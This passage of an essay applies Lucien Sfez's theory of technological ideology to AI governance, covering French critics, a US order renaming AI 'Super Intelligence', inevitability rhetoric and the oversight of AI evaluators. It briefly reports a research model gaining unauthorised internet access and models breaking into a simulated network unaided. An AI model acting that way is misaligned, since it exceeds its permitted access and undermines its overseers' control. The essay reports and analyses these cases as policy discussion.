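Robert's account of ideology is harder for Sfez to fit into his theory. Robert thinks that ideology works mainly by keeping people from asking the relevant political and ethical questions. Promoters describe a barely working system as "already there", so that anyone who criticises it seems to be attacking something that exists. They show how computers help disabled and elderly people, although Robert thinks firms and administrations mostly use computers to organise and monitor what people do. He supports this last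 claim in other books but only asserts it here. Al Gore's programme of "information superhighways" is a better example. Robert says people can question the programme if it is described as political marketing, but critics have nothing left to say if it is described as part of society's imaginary.

On this view, nobody needs a symbolic operation. Forty unconnected advertisements can work as well as one grand story to keep people from asking who will see their data, and possibly better, since there is no single claim to refute. We could then use Sfez's test to judge whether technology can found a state, but we would miss much of the power it gives to people who already run one. His definition of ideology allows for this power, but the founding test does not measure it. One could study how often such messages keep people from asking questions by comparing what members of parliament ask ministers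 before the government installs a system with what they ask afterwards.

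## What the argument shows about who governs AI

According to the memorial site Emoria, Sfez died in Paris on 30 December 2018, almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Applying his argument to today's AI companies means extending it to events he did not live to see, and he might have objected to the result. His complaint about politicians who repeat the computer industry's slogans applies to AI easily enough. It is harder to say whether his ideas help show who decides what AI companies may do.

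### The neutral tool

Several French critics of AI have recently made arguments similar to Sfez's. In *Techno parade*, Christophe Masutti of the free software association Framasoft, writing as Framatophe (2025), complains that radio programmes about generative AI always end with the remark that it is neither good nor bad and everything depends on how people use it. He thinks the remark suits people in power because it resembles the government principle of "technological neutrality", under which public authorities don't favour one technique over another. French senators added the principle to an energy bill in July 2025. If the state may not choose, whoever already dominates the market chooses instead. Masutti says that Microsoft got its systems into European institutions this way, at the expense of alternatives.

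This fits Sfez's definition of ideology, since a modest-sounding phrase hides a choice about who gets to decide. But Masutti does not list Sfez among his references. He draws on Marx, Ellul and Winner, and uses *technologie* to mean the whole system from knowledge to working equipment, whereas Sfez used it to mean talk about technology.

Masutti is too hard on the principle. One of his examples is the European Commission, which speaks of new cars emitting no CO2 from 2035 rather than of a ban on combustion engines. He calls this a pirouette, because combustion engines emit CO2. But an emissions rule can bind manufacturers just as firmly, and it will still make sense if somebody invents a new kind of car. An AI regulator might likewise prefer to write rules about what a system can do rather than name particular programs.

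Guillaume Carbou (2025), in *En finir avec la neutralité de l’IA*, attacks the idea that AI is a neutral tool by examining the technology itself, which Sfez set aside. AI needs concentrated capital and centralised processing of personal data, so a society that adopts it gives a few firms more control over how the tools work, whatever people use them for. Carbou also mentions teachers who no longer set homework because they fear having to mark machine-written essays, even if their own students never cheat. These teachers are reacting to a story about AI, as a follower of Sfez could say, but the story is true because chatbots can write the essays.

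Another of Carbou's examples supports Sfez's argument better. Carbou says that the feats of generative AI encourage a belief that technology is all-powerful, and asks why a government would pay to prevent epidemics if AI is going to produce miraculous vaccines. In this case a promise affects public spending before anyone has a vaccine. Carbou calls this an effect of technique, but in Sfez's vocabulary it is an effect of *technology*.

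### Calling all of it Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order directing US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms (quoted in Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026), by the linguist Tony Thorne, reports that Trump called people who refused "THE ENEMY".

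The new name, Super Intelligence, usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order, however, defines it by the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. The strongest models of 2026 may or may not deserve the name, but the film program clearly does not. The order names the whole field after its most advanced part, which is fetishism in Sfez's sense.

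Thorne had asked ChatGPT to choose between the two terms, and its reply included a good objection to the new one, that it can make a prediction sound like a description of something that already exists. Trump defended the new term on 4 December by saying, according to Giella, "It's not artificial, it's super." The word "artificial" at least reminds people that somebody made the thing and could have made it differently. Without it, they may find it a little easier to think of this intelligence as something that simply arrived, which Sfez called reification.

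The old name, "artificial intelligence", was not neutral either. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 funding application for a summer workshop. A contributor to La Grande Conversation (2026) points out that anyone who uses the term assumes that human intelligence and machine intelligence both exist. A writer for La Vie des idées (2025) adds that words normally used for people, such as "intelligence" and "learning", are widespread in an ideology that serves the Californian technology industry.

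So far the order has changed little. Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the "Era of Super Intelligence" on a website whose menu still read "Lead the World in AI". More than two months after the order, Giella found agencies that still said AI. The order sets no date for the change, so they were not necessarily disobeying it. Sfez's rule that a fiction has to fit people's shared habits could explain the slow start, since nearly everyone is in the habit of saying AI.

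Politico described Trump's order as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit at which technology executives signed a separate accord. Trump praised this self-regulation pact as "morally binding". A grander name for the technology and a promise of good behaviour from its makers could both help to prevent stricter rules.

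But "super intelligence" also sounds more dangerous than "AI". Trump added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, uses the same word when he urges leaders not to hand society over to AI. The name may have been meant to sell the technology, but a senator who wants to license superintelligent systems can now quote the president to show that they exist.

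### Is AI inevitable?

The French essayist Irénée Régnauld opens La Fabrique's *La sommation technologique* (2026) with the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. As he describes it, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the leaders there that anything slowing AI development had to go, starting with Europe's digital regulations. Régnauld calls this a summons to fall in line. He also thinks the quarrel between America and Europe distracts from what they agree on. The day before Vance's speech, Emmanuel Macron had announced 109 billion euros, most of it private money, for data centres in France. Although the two governments disagreed about regulating AI, neither questioned whether to build it.

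Local politicians talk the same way. In Bordeaux, a town hall run by ecologists has backed a huge data centre. Régnauld cites a news report whose headline comes from the remark "this is the world we live in". The remark has the fatalism that Sfez found in histories of machines.

Masutti shows that French leaders spoke like this long before chatbots. In November 1981 President Mitterrand said that computing could bring unemployment and loneliness if people handled it badly, or create jobs if they introduced it intelligently. He took for granted that it would be introduced and left open only how. In 1985 the government launched a plan to bring computing to schools. Masutti, who was one of the pupils, sums up its message as a warning that they would be unemployed if they did not get on with computers.

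Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied such talk more systematically in *Talking AI into Being* (2022), which compares the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, although the hopes attached to it differed considerably between countries. They argue that governments help bring about the future they describe by using the same documents to direct money and rules towards it. In Sfez's terms, this is a fiction that becomes real, here through public spending.

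Benjamin Pajot (2025), in *Le solutionnisme technologique*, thinks that the belief in a technical fix for every social problem is powerful because its promoters present it as the only possible path. He says they start with a solution and then look for a problem to match, as with internet-connected refrigerators. Pontoizeau (2025), in *L’obsolescence programmée de l’intelligence artificielle générative grand public*, finds something messianic in how companies present generative AI, although every earlier machine was eventually overtaken by another.

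Simply denying inevitability overlooks the fact that people can make a technique very hard to avoid. Carbou's example is the car. Once people had cars, shops, schools and hospitals moved further apart, and then people needed cars to reach them. He expects something similar with AI. An employee whose colleagues all write their reports with a chatbot may soon have no real choice about using one. A forecast that everyone will have to use AI can therefore be false when somebody makes it and true twenty years later, partly because enough people believed it. Sfez's definition of fiction allows for this, but his scorn for determinism can make it easy to miss. Objections are therefore worth more early on, while refusing is still easy.

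In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause is a small piece of evidence against the view that technique advances by its own momentum, because people at the firm decided to stop and later decided to start again.

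However, the more careful believers in inevitability argue that nobody will stop for long, because a firm or country that did would lose to rivals that carried on. A pause of less than two weeks at one company does not test that claim. Testing it would take a much longer pause, or an agreement among competitors with some way to check compliance. The claim is also not determinism in Sfez's sense, because it is about how rivals will behave, which depends on money, chips and laws that governments can partly change. Judging it requires studying those things, as Miège would have insisted, as well as analysing speeches.

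Neither Régnauld nor Masutti simply wants to stop AI. Régnauld criticises people who treat a moratorium as the only answer but do not challenge the economic order that funds AI. Masutti objects that AI is a collection of very different techniques, so it is confused to reject all of it as one thing. Someone could, for example, want the police to give up face recognition and still want hospitals to use software that reads scans. Condemning "AI" in general is much the same mistake as calling all of it Super Intelligence.

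### Who checks the experts

Sfez thought engineers told the weakest stories about technology, but some engineers in AI now tell the grandest. Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, has published books since the 1990s about intelligent and "spiritual" machines and about the "singularity", the moment when an artificial superintelligence is supposed to appear. An essay in Ill Will proposes reading the singularity as an allegory of the present instead of a forecast. That may be good literary criticism, but it leaves the forecast untested.

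Sfez would not have been reassured that some of the stories are frightening, because in the 2002 article he classed tales of apocalypse as love for technique. His example was Philippe Quéau, who had specialised in predicting that all the world's computers would stop. A warning from an AI executive advertises the power of the product, and it can also suggest that only the people who built the system understand it well enough to control it.

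The warning may still be correct. A claim that serves the person making it should be checked, but the benefit to that person doesn't show whether the claim is true. Two examples that Pajot mentions together illustrate this. AlphaFold, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its success is both real and very good for Google. Pajot also repeats a claim that AI lets researchers discover up to 44 per cent more new materials. That figure appears to come from a paper by a doctoral student at MIT, which the university disowned in May 2025, two months after Pajot's study came out, because it had no confidence in the data. Both claims flattered the AI industry, so asking who benefited could not have shown which one was reliable.

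Tests of what a system can do also influence regulation. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. A legislator who then wants stricter rules is responding to what a machine did as well as to what people say about machines. Sfez's method is more useful afterwards, when ministers and journalists retell the result and may forget to mention that nobody was defending the network.

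Few people can run such tests, and those who can often need a company's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside them and publish what they find, but the companies keep some power to redact it. Sfez counted a narrator in complete command among the marks of utopia. Evaluators who can publish weaken a company's command of the narrative, though its power to redact restores some of it. How much depends on what the company may delete, and on whether anyone independent can see the deleted text and judge the reason.

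The US government has so far relied mainly on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give them access to models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight. Three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would go further. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a public regulator and let the government block dangerous models.

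There is a serious case for leaving much of this to the companies. They see a dangerous ability first, know their systems best, and can act the same day, while a law takes years and may describe models that nobody uses any more. OpenAI's pause supports this view. But OpenAI also decided when it was safe to resume, while its competitors kept working. Outsiders can't take a firm to court over a "morally binding" pact.

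Defenders of rule by experts can point out that societies already let specialists license medicines and aircraft that ordinary voters could not inspect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that if a future discovery made it easy for small groups to cause mass destruction, only very effective policing and global governance might prevent it. Masutti calls such a programme a benevolent dictatorship and attributes it to the investor Peter Thiel, which is odd because Thiel has publicly warned against a world government set up in the name of safety.

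Bostrom's story, like the social contract, includes an account of who may command people. If a story about technology ever founds a political order, it may well be one about danger. The proposals in Congress are much more modest, since they would add an office to a state whose authority already rests on elections.

Voters can have some control over the people who judge a drug trial without repeating it themselves. Legislators can change a regulator's powers or dismiss its head, courts can hear appeals, and other scientists can look for mistakes if the data are public. An AI regulator would need the same kinds of checks, as would the evaluators inside AI companies, who now depend on the firms they examine for access.

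Régnauld wants ordinary people to have a say much earlier. He argues for democratic control over the design of technology, with a role for trade unions and local authorities, and for a right not to digitise certain activities at all. People could then question a system before it was built, whereas evaluators usually start once the model exists. Testers would still be needed, because town hall staff can decide whether they want a chatbot to answer residents' letters, but they can't find out for themselves whether the model behind it could break into the town's computers.
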